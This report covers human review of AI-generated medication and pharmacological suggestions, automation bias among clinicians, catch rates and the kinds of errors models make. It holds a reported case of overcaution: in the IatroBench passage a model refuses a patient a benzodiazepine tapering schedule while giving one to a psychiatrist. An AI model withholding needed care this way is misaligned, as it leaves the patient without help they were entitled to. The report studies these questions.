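# Human review of AI-generated biochemical and pharmacological suggestions: when it catches dangerous errors and when it becomes rubber-stamping

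## What human review is and how it turns into rubber-stamping

In human review, often called human-in-the-loop review, a person must approve, change or reject an AI system's suggestion before anyone acts on it. A suggestion here means any output that proposes an action, such as a dose, a drug, a prescription renewal, a molecule to make or a step in a laboratory protocol. Some of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and generate it, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Others are narrower programs built for a single task.

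Human review is meant to prevent harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) identifies risk mitigation as the main objective of human oversight, the broader practice of monitoring AI systems and intervening when they fail. The European Union's AI Act requires this oversight for high-risk systems. It also requires their providers to enable awareness of the human tendency to over-rely on AI outputs, a provision that Laux and Ruschemeier examine in detail in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. However, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy authority for the EU's institutions, warns that merely including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing harmful outcomes.

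### From model output to patient

A hypothetical hospital pharmacy receives 500 AI medication suggestions a day. One is for a man on a surgical ward with a blood clot in his leg. The model uses his weight, diagnosis and yesterday's laboratory results to calculate the full standard dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. The kidneys clear this drug from the body, but his kidney function fell sharply overnight. At the full dose, the drug will build up in his blood, and he may bleed.

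The dose appears on a doctor's screen as a draft order, which the doctor can sign, change or discard. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of decision in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. Intensive-care doctors chose a dose, saw the AI's dose, and then confirmed or changed their own. In the invented hospital, a signed order goes next to a pharmacist, who can compare it with the laboratory results and call the doctor. A technician prepares the syringe, and a nurse checks the name, drug and dose before giving the injection. Any of these people could stop it, but the nurse sees an ordinary signed order that doesn't show the dose came from an AI. Nobody can take the dose back after the injection, though a blood test may still lead someone to cancel the next one.

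A hospital can place its reviewers at different points along this path. Under approval before action, no suggestion takes effect until a person agrees to it, and this is human review in the strict sense. Under checking afterwards, suggestions take effect at once and a person later reads all of them or a sample. Later checks can reveal a repeated error, such as a model using outdated kidney results for every patient, and so protect future patients. They protect the current patient only if they happen before the patient receives the drug.

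The remaining arrangement is escalation, in which most suggestions go straight through and a person sees only those that the system flags, either because its confidence is low or because a rule singles out the drug. The reviewer has fewer cases and more time for each, but cannot catch errors in suggestions that aren't flagged. For example, a dose calculated correctly from yesterday's kidney result may not trigger a flag. If the system flags 60% of its dangerous suggestions and the reviewer catches 90% of those, the arrangement catches only 54% overall.

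### Counting what gets through

A suggestion is dangerous if carrying it out as written could cause serious harm. This report counts all others as sound, which is a simplification because many are merely clumsy. The reviewer either stops or approves each suggestion, so there are four possible outcomes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) likewise treats oversight as a signal-detection task, in which an observer has to pick out the faulty outputs and can err by missing one or raising a false alarm.

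Here is one day in the pharmacy, with 1% of the 500 suggestions dangerous and a fairly good reviewer:

| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous suggestion | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sound suggestion | 20 | 475 | 495 |
| Total | 24 | 476 | 500 |

The base rate is the share of all suggestions that are dangerous (5 in 500, or 1%). The catch rate is the share of dangerous suggestions that the reviewer rejects, corrects or escalates (4 in 5, or 80%). The false rejection rate is the share of sound suggestions that the reviewer rejects (20 in 495, or about 4%). The catch rate is easy to confuse with the share of rejections that were justified, but a reviewer can catch most dangerous suggestions even when, as here, only 4 of her 24 rejections were justified.

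What a safety officer most needs to know follows directly:

**dangerous suggestions that get through = number of suggestions × base rate × (1 − catch rate)**

For the pharmacy, the formula gives 500 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 1 error getting through a day, or about 365 a year. Without review, 5 a day would get through. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% halves the number that get through, and so does using a model with half the base rate. The formula doesn't include false rejections, which make 20 patients a day wait while someone sorts out an order that was fine.

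"Gets through" means past this reviewer, and a later check may still catch the error. If the nurse independently caught half of the errors that reached her, the daily figure would drop to 0.5, but independence is a strong assumption when each person knows that someone else has already looked. The formula and table also leave out drugs that the system should have proposed but didn't.

Rubber-stamping is approval that hardly depends on whether a suggestion is sound, so it can be measured by how close the approval rates for sound and dangerous suggestions are. The reviewer in the table approves 96% of the sound ones and 20% of the dangerous ones, a gap of 76 percentage points. A colleague who also approved 476 suggestions a day but chose the 24 to reject at random would catch a dangerous suggestion about once every four days and let nearly 5 a day through.

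Both reviewers approve 95.2% of suggestions. A manager who looks only at that rate cannot tell them apart and may draw the wrong conclusion from it, because a perfect reviewer in this pharmacy would approve 99%. Good suggestions should lead to a high approval rate. To find out whether inattention also contributes, someone has to know which suggestions were dangerous, and an approval log does not include that information.

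Careful reviewers can also meet this definition. A pharmacist who reads every order with care will approve good and bad doses alike if the screen lacks the one result needed to tell them apart.

### Automation bias

The best-studied route to rubber-stamping is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists measured it in simulated cockpits and control tasks long before LLMs. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when the doctor signs for the full dose. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out, as when the same patient also takes a painkiller that promotes bleeding, no warning appears, and nobody notices.

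*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early demonstration, a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues. During an engine fire, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

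Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment that tested people with and without an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to keep a cursor on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges, and press the correct button for each event, such as a gauge drifting into its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always right.

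Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, and students without it missed 0.18, so the first group noticed 59% and the second 97%. (The report's discussion gives 65% for the first group, which does not match the mean it reports.) The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions. One of them followed none, and 23% of the group followed all six.

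Students who felt more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Blind faith in the aid does not explain their behavior as well, because on average they underrated its accuracy and still followed it. They thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

The students responded correctly 94% of the time when the aid was right, but followed it 65% of the time when it was wrong. Viewed as reviewers, they therefore caught about 35% of the wrong instructions. They let most errors through, but this was not pure rubber-stamping, because their approval still depended somewhat on whether the instruction was sound.

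But the aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. The aid is worth having if every event matters equally, but it may not be if the 12 include the events that kill someone. The same problem applies to any medical system whose evaluation reports average accuracy, because an average counts a fatal error the same as a minor one.

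These were students earning course credit in something like a video game, so the percentages should not be applied to hospitals. A later section covers trials with clinicians. The pattern probably does carry over, as do some discouraging results on obvious remedies. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work either alone or in pairs, and adding a second person produced no detectable drop in either kind of error. The co-pilots had to do multiplication sums at the same time, which makes them a reasonable model of a busy second checker. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not reliably help, nor did printing the word "Verify" beside each one.

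Only explicit teaching about automation bias made a difference. It reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6 but did not change omission errors. This result gives modest experimental support to the AI Act's emphasis on awareness, but students who knew about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

Researchers disagree about what causes the bias. One account attributes it mainly to inattention, which Skitka tested with written scenarios. Seventy students read that a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other, and learned how reliable each source was. With both readings in plain view, the bias vanished. The average choice was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), and students mostly backed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people who follow a wrong instruction have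 usually failed to look at the contrary evidence, rather than seen it and discounted it. This inference is plausible but indirect, because the experimenters did not track where students looked during the flight task.

In two further scenarios, one involving a possible emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, one source indicated that action was needed and the other that it was not. Students tended to follow whichever source indicated action, whether it was the computer or the gauge. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be a preference for taking action.

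Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also treat attention as central. They find that complacency, a related failure in which people stop monitoring a machine properly, arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey also trace both complacency and automation bias to overtrust. Jovchevski and colleagues add that automation bias tends to grow when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the user's analysis. A dose suggestion is a recommendation of this kind. The danger remains even on a quiet shift, since a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues also discuss, found automation bias in people with only one task to do.

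Reviewers can also trust AI too little. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake sometimes discount its advice even where it outperforms them, which is called algorithm aversion. In the four-cell table, it appears as false rejections.

### Four causes of a missed error

Suppose the pharmacist approves the full dose of anticoagulant and the man bleeds. At least four different things could have happened, so automation bias isn't necessarily the explanation.

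Perhaps she never opened the overnight kidney result, which was one click away. Jovchevski and colleagues call this weak automation bias, where a person follows the machine without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. They regard it as a kind of negligence.

The reviewer may have lacked the information because the laboratory had not yet released the result, or because the review screen still showed yesterday's. By Jovchevski and colleagues' account, this is not automation bias, because nothing available to her contradicted the suggestion. They would also excuse an error caused by an unreasonable workload. That is a sensible way to assign blame, but the dose still reaches the patient, and the case belongs in the same cell of the table.

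She may have seen the result but not known that this drug needs a lower dose when the kidneys fail. The flight experiments are of little help here, since the task was simple and every student had learned the correct response beforehand. A pharmacist facing a rare drug, or a chemist facing an unfamiliar reaction, is in a much worse position, and vigilance can't make up for the missing knowledge.

The pharmacist may also have seen the problem, understood it, and not acted. Jovchevski and colleagues reserve the term strong automation bias for people who follow the machine while aware of evidence against it. Their most serious example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War and killed three aircrew. The operators followed its threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. A pharmacist may approve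 an order mainly because the doctor who signed it is senior, the ward is waiting, and rejecting it takes a phone call while approving it takes a click, rather than because she trusts the computer.

An approval log has the same entry in all four cases. A record of which results she opened can show whether she looked, and a copy of the screen at the time can show whether there was anything to find. To learn how she reasoned, someone has to ask her soon afterwards, without threatening her job, what she thought the kidney result meant for the dose.

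## Which errors the review must catch

A reviewer can catch only the errors she can see. Whoever sets up a review therefore needs a list of the mistakes the AI system is likely to make and what a person would have to look at to notice each one. The list shows what the review screen must display and which errors software could catch with less effort.

### Making the list

The most direct method is to run the system on past patients' records and have an expert read the results. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave coded patient records from north-west England to OpenAI's LLM gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, and asked it to find medication problems and propose solutions. A clinician then graded its answers for 277 patients, chosen to include many with complicated or risky prescriptions.

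The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, but it got both the problems and the remedy fully right for only 46.9% of all 277 patients. The researchers sorted the 178 failures in the remaining cases by cause, and a clinician judged how much harm would follow if someone carried out the advice unchecked.

A hospital could do the same with a few hundred of its own cases before the system goes live. It should run each case several times, because gpt-oss-120b often gave different answers to the same record, and its scores were highly consistent for only 14% of patients. The expert should write down the problems before opening the model's answer. The clinician in this study saw the answers first and agreed with the model on whether a patient needed any intervention 95.7% of the time. Given how much the model's own answers varied, the expected agreement was at most 87.8%, so Normand and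 colleagues conclude that seeing the answers inflated the agreement.

Even a careful trial will miss rare errors. An error that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has only about a 24% chance of appearing in a trial of 277 patients. The pharmacy's own incident reports and collections of known hazards can help identify some of the errors a trial misses. *RxSafeBench* (2025), a set of simulated consultations for testing LLMs, draws on a database of more than 35,000 entries covering contraindications, drug interactions and approved uses.

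### What makes an error visible

For a review, sorting errors by what the reviewer needs in order to notice them is more useful than sorting them by cause, which helps the people who build the model.

A reviewer can catch some errors from the suggestion alone. If a draft order calls for 50 mg of a drug that people normally take in doses of 5 mg, a pharmacist who knows the drug can catch the mistake at a glance, and so can a program with a dose limit. Other errors are subtler. Normand and colleagues describe a 76-year-old woman who took amitriptyline every night. The model rightly identified the drug as a poor choice for her but recommended stopping it immediately, when she needed a gradual reduction. For another woman, it proposed stopping the contraceptive pill first and discussing an alternative afterwards. Both suggestions had a reasonable aim but an unsafe way of reaching it, which an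 alert pharmacist could spot without opening the patient's record.

The full anticoagulant dose for the man on the surgical ward, by contrast, looks normal until someone checks it against his overnight kidney result. Strong recent models still make this kind of mistake. *RxEval* (2026), a test of medication recommendations, documents cases in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro overlooked a recorded allergy or a drug the patient was already taking. In other cases, they failed to infer impaired kidney function from laboratory values and adjust the prescription.

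The patient's record can also be incomplete. Normand and colleagues describe a frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure who had come off four heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four, which the clinician considered inappropriate for someone at her stage of life. The model had received only coded entries, without the free-text notes where a doctor might have explained what she wanted from treatment. A pharmacist whose review screen shows only the model's input would also lack those notes.

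Other errors come to light only when someone checks an outside source. In three separate cases, gpt-oss-120b misdescribed Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate: once as containing the blood thinner clopidogrel, once as a calcium channel blocker and once as an opioid. Checking a drug dictionary takes seconds, and software could do it. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* reports that several LLMs invented drug names, doses or side effects when they answered obscure questions from China's pharmacist licensing exam. Claims about rare drug interactions also need checking. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, a review that also covers medication safety, reports that LLMs did well on common interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines published after their training. References need checking too, because an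 invented citation supporting an unusual dose looks genuine until someone searches for the article.

Omissions may be the hardest errors to notice, because everything in the suggestion can be correct. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a 67-year-old woman on the anticoagulant warfarin who receives trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary infection. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect. Her doctor should either choose another antibiotic, or lower the warfarin dose slightly and test her clotting from the third to fifth day. If an order includes the antibiotic and the lower dose but no blood test, nothing in it is wrong, so the reviewer has to know that the test is needed. On four cases of this type, the best of the older models they tested, which included GPT-4o, gave correct but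 incomplete advice.

An order that lacks the blood test it requires is dangerous, so it counts towards the base rate, and a reviewer can send it back. But a drug that the system never proposed isn't in the queue, so approving or rejecting orders one by one cannot catch the omission. Somebody has to look at the patient's treatment as a whole. Normand and colleagues found that the model several times failed to flag that a patient on methotrexate was not receiving folic acid, which protects against some of the drug's side effects.

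### How often current models make harmful suggestions

The error rate depends on the task and on what researchers count as harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent measurement and covers treatment advice in general, including tests and follow-up as well as drugs. Its 100 cases came from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Three physicians rated each plausible action in a case from 1 to 9, according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms. A model made a severe error if it recommended an action that all three considered severely harmful, or left out one whose absence all three considered severely harmful.

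The study covered 20 LLMs and 4 clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering, including models from 2026. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, so even the worst system did better than no advice.

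In one of the drug cases, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy, and wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a cautious second attempt reasonable and gave a detailed plan with protective drugs, a slower infusion and frequent monitoring. Guidance is to stop nivolumab after a reaction this severe, but a reviewer who doesn't know that could easily approve the plan because it looks careful.

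These percentages don't measure how many patients were injured. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the model had implied it but not stated it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The cases were also puzzling enough that a doctor had asked a specialist, and most of the pharmacy's 500 daily suggestions would be more routine. Omissions may not make up 80% of the errors in a hospital's own system. In Wu and colleagues' NOHARM study, they made up a smaller share of severe errors among the stronger models.

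In its medication reviews, gpt-oss-120b made a different mix of errors. For 85 patients, it identified some of the problems correctly but not all. At least one problem it raised was wrong for 57 of them, while for the other 28 everything it raised was right but it missed something. The clinician graded the failures using World Health Organization categories. If someone had followed the advice, 48.3% would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm, and 7.5% moderate harm, meaning extra treatment or permanent injury. One failure was potentially severe because the model advised stopping verapamil at once, without recognizing that the patient needed it to control their heart rate. Reviews of long-term medication may offer fewer chances to cause serious harm than emergency prescribing does.

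Counts of omissions are less certain than they look, since they depend on what the grader expects a complete answer to contain. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored six models on 60 scenarios written so that caution conflicts with necessary care. In one, a patient cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks and has ten days left of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped abruptly. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a tapering schedule in all five graded answers, but gave one every time when a psychiatrist asked. Overall, it averaged 0.16 on a 0–3 scale for harmful statements and 0.79 on a 0–4 scale for harmful omissions.

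But an Opus model did that grading, and a second grader, Gemini 3 Flash, found no omission harm in 86.6% of the answers where Opus had found some. Two physicians who applied the second grader's rubric to a sample agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras attributes the graders' disagreement to how the rubric treats refusals. A hospital also has to define what a complete order for each high-risk drug includes before it can count omissions.

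Studies of narrower tasks give figures closer to a pharmacist's work. *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* compared chatbots' advice on how long to stop blood-thinning drugs before a nerve block or spinal anaesthetic with 2025 guidelines, and counted an interval as dangerous if it was too short. ChatGPT gave a dangerous interval in 20% of evaluations and no specific interval in another 16%. Gemini gave a dangerous interval in 12%, no answer in 4% and an overly cautious interval in 22%. Overall accuracy was almost the same (64% for ChatGPT and 62% for Gemini), but a reviewer would have different errors to catch. Gemini's overly cautious intervals would delay more procedures or leave patients without protection against clots for longer.

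*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* provides a rare human comparison, using the first senior ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. In that study, 3.1% of DeepSeek's records, 2% of ChatGPT's and 0.8% of the physicians' met the definition of high harm, a score of at least 4 on the study's potential-harm scale. Each group had 256 records, so the physicians' figure represents only two records.

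Much higher rates are still cited, and most come from older models. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* tested models released in 2022 and 2023 on seven complicated cases. Clinicians reported potentially life-threatening recommendations in 57.1% of assessments for Claude-2, 38.8% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for Llama-2-70b and 16.3% for GPT-4. These numbers should not be used to describe a current system.

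The same caution applies to hallucination rates. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, checked 450 LLM-written consultation notes and found invented content in only 1.47% of sentences, but 84 of those sentences could have changed a diagnosis or treatment, about one for every five notes. Equally serious omissions were more than three times as common, at 286. In one comparison, better instructions to the model cut serious omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes.

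Newer models seem to invent less. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that models recent in early 2025, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, generally hallucinated less than earlier ones on the same test. Searching for sources and reasoning step by step reduced the rate further but did not eliminate it. Among the later failures of gpt-oss-120b, only 14% were factual errors of any kind. The other 86% came from misjudging the patient's circumstances, the uncertainty of the case or the way care works in practice. A review designed mainly to catch invented facts would therefore miss most of those failures.

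### A suggestion nobody reviewed

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He developed hallucinations and paranoia, and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per liter, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal.

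The doctors never saw his conversation, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him. From the dates, they presume he used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning, and it did not ask why they wanted to know. The man recalled reading that the swap was possible, though probably for purposes such as cleaning.

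One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a reviewer would have needed to know how the man meant to use the bromide. A pharmacist asked to approve sodium bromide as a daily seasoning would almost certainly have refused, but if shown only a chemical answer about substitutes for chloride, might have found nothing wrong with it. The danger lay in that use, and only the man knew about it. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to terms of use that tell people not to rely on the output as their sole source, which in effect makes the user the reviewer.

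### Five dangerous suggestions a day

The invented pharmacy's 5 dangerous suggestions a day assume a base rate of 1%, which is not high compared with the 2% to 3% of highly harmful poisoning records. If the pharmacist catches 90% of the 5, one gets through every two days. If she catches 20%, four get through every day, or about 1,460 a year. A later section covers measured catch rates.

Now suppose the hospital buys a better model that halves the base rate. With a catch rate of 90%, one dangerous suggestion gets through every four days instead of every two. If the catch rate slips to 80%, the figure returns to one every two days. At 50%, more than one gets through each day, which is worse than before the purchase. The better the reviewer was, the smaller the drop in catch rate that cancels the model's improvement. If the pharmacist who caught only 20% stopped reading altogether, the better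 model would still reduce the daily number from 4 to 2.5.

The catch rate may slip because dangerous suggestions have become rarer, an effect that a later section takes up. It can also fall while the pharmacist works exactly as carefully as before, if the new model removes mainly the errors she was already catching. The table divides the 5 dangerous suggestions by what makes them visible, with assumed catch rates that average 90%:

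| What the reviewer needs | Dangerous suggestions a day | Assumed catch rate | Get through each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suggestion alone | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| The patient's record | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| An outside source | 1 | 80% | 0.2 |
| Knowledge of what is missing | 1 | 80% | 0.2 |
| Total | 5 | 90% | 0.5 |

An update that eliminates the two obvious errors cuts the number of dangerous suggestions by 40%, but one still gets past the pharmacist every two days. The pharmacist's catch rate drops to 83% because the easy errors are gone. The vendor can truthfully report a much safer model even though patients are no safer. An update that only halves the missing-test errors reduces dangerous suggestions by 10% but lowers the number that get through by 20%.

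Real updates could resemble the first of these, since a reviewer can see the errors that *RxEval* documents in GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro only with the patient's record open. Before accepting a new model, the pharmacy should therefore rerun its trial cases and compare the errors row by row.

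## How often clinicians catch wrong suggestions

Researchers measure catch rates by deliberately showing clinicians wrong suggestions and counting how many they stop. In the main experiments, catch rates ranged from about 16% to 83%. In the invented pharmacy, more than 4 dangerous suggestions would get through each day at the lowest rate, and fewer than 1 at the highest. A catch rate means little without a description of the errors, how much time the reviewers had and what they expected to find.

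### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

The highest figure comes from Imperial College London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors individually in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Every patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor examined the patient and chose hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. After seeing the AI's doses on a screen, the doctor chose doses again and said whether they would stop the AI's doses if these were about to be given automatically.

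The AI was fictitious, and the researchers wrote every suggestion. They made some unsafe by setting the dose of one or both drugs far too high or far too low. One unsafe suggestion was a steep increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Each doctor saw six patients, two of them with unsafe suggestions, for a total of 228 decisions. The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe suggestions (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the 152 safe ones.

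The paper's abstract gives 92% instead of 83% because it also counts doctors who didn't stop the unsafe dose but asked for a senior colleague's help. The senior would most likely have rejected the dose. Catch rates normally include escalation, which supports using 92%, but these doctors were asking for support with their own decision, not reporting a suspicious dose. They wanted help in 40% of cases before seeing the AI's doses and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one. They asked for help in about 7 of the 13 or so cases where they didn't stop the unsafe dose, which is roughly what one would expect if asking for help had nothing to do with noticing the error.

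Doctors also asked for help after 36% of the safe suggestions. A hospital that relies on the 92% therefore needs a senior clinician who can answer many calls about safe doses and still recognize an unsafe one.

Several features of the experiment favored detection. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have inflated the stopping rate. They allowed about 7 minutes per patient and put no time pressure on the doctors. Each doctor had just committed to a dose, so an extreme suggestion stood out against it. The researchers had also told the doctors that the AI had been tested only on past records, not yet on patients as they came in. A third of the suggestions were unsafe, and the doctors had to say each time whether they would stop the AI, a question they would not face so directly on an ordinary approval screen.

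A doctor who rejects a bad suggestion can still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as the change in the doctor's dose divided by the gap between the doctor's first dose and the AI's. For example, a doctor who plans 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a suggestion of 500 and settles on 180 has moved 80 of a possible 400, which gives an influence of 0.2. This doctor may well reject the 500, yet the patient still gets 80% more fluid than the doctor first intended. The researchers found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe suggestions, though the study was too small to show that the influence was equal. A hospital that counts only rejections would miss this influence.

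The 29% is also hard to interpret because nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis, and the doctors' first doses for the same patient varied widely. Some of the rejections of safe doses probably reflect ordinary disagreement among doctors, which would be rarer for a drug with an agreed dosing table.

In a small test of social pressure, the nurse in the room followed a script and tried up to three times to change each doctor's mind in one of their two unsafe cases. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it.

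### Errors in text that reads well

The lowest detection rate in the range comes from a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and that 13% of the clinicians found none.

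The clinicians were no better at detecting hallucinations when the clinical stakes were higher. If they had been passing over only false details that wouldn't change the treatment, as a busy reader reasonably may, they should have caught more of the errors that mattered. Ashoo does not report how often they flagged true statements, so 15.8% could mean that they couldn't tell true from false, or that they could but seldom objected.

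Biro and colleagues (2025) had already found low catch rates among more experienced doctors. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. The physicians missed two-thirds of these on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, and only one corrected all four.

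Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in the four drafts. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Five of the 20 physicians noticed this last error.

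At least 13 physicians missed each error, but no more than 9 sent any one faulty draft unedited. So for every error, at least 4 physicians edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of careful checking would have counted these reviews as careful. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

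### How many errors clinicians miss without AI

The physicians who overlooked ketoacidosis in an AI draft might also have overlooked it when writing their own reply, so a low catch rate doesn't show that the AI caused the misses. Biro and colleagues' figures can't show whether they would have, because every message came with a draft.

An experiment from before LLMs reached clinics provides the missing comparison. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient came with a list of three or eight drugs, one of which was unsafe for that patient. Clinical experts chose errors that could not reasonably be disputed, and most were serious.

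The prescribing software's warnings varied by patient. For three patients, it warned about the dangerous drug. For another three, it failed to warn about the dangerous drug and falsely warned about a safe one. For the remaining three, the researchers turned the warnings off and told the students so. Students could always open a standard drug reference. The researchers had told them that the warnings were highly accurate but sometimes wrong, so they should always double-check.

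With the warnings off, students caught 51% of the dangerous drugs. Correct warnings raised this to 92%, and wrong ones lowered it to 22%. Students also left out the safe drug in 64% of the cases where the software falsely warned against it, compared with 7% for a similar safe drug when the warnings were off.

In Lyell and colleagues' study, students missed 49% of the dangerous drugs with no software help and 78% when the software gave faulty warnings. The faulty warnings therefore account for 29 percentage points of the misses. Without the unaided comparison, it would have been natural to blame the software for all of them. The rest came from gaps in knowledge, haste or inattention, and a more reliable warning system would address those better than teaching students about trust in software.

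By these figures, even a poor warning system would help students catch more dangerous drugs. Suppose the software gives no warning for a share *s* of dangerous drugs and warns correctly about the rest. Students would catch 92% × (1 − *s*) + 22% × *s*, which exceeds their unaided 51% if *s* is below about 59%. However, the calculation ignores the harm from false warnings and assumes that students check no less carefully as the software improves. The researchers' later analysis suggests that the second assumption is doubtful.

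That analysis, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), used the software's log to measure how much the students checked. When students opened the drug reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it with the warnings off, 27% with wrong warnings and 18% with correct ones. Fewer students opened the entry for the dangerous drug when the software wrongly gave no warning than when the warnings were off. Those who did not open it were more likely to miss the error.

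With wrong warnings, 46% of participants missed the dangerous drug even though they had opened the entry that would have exposed it, compared with 35% with no warnings. So a log of the pages a reviewer opened is useful evidence of neglect when a page is missing, but much weaker evidence of care when the page is there.

The percentages are a poor guide to how a hospital pharmacist would perform, because the students had little experience of prescribing and no real patient was at risk. The comparison between the three conditions is more informative, because each student worked under all of them.

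### Whether the effect is automation bias

The best-known trial with an LLM is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025; published in NEJM AI in 2026). 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations for each case, and they could also use ordinary medical resources. Half the doctors received advice without errors, while the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six cases.

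Other physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% for doctors given sound advice and 73.3% for those given advice that included errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Doctors given sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

These averages include the three cases where both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors given planted errors put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the flawed cases. This is a rough estimate of the catch rate, and probably too high. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of the doctors counted as resisting the wrong advice may never have read it.

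This trial shows that doctors remained vulnerable to automation bias after AI training. It doesn't support Ashoo's conclusion that the training made no difference, because every doctor in both groups had taken the course, leaving no untrained doctors for comparison.

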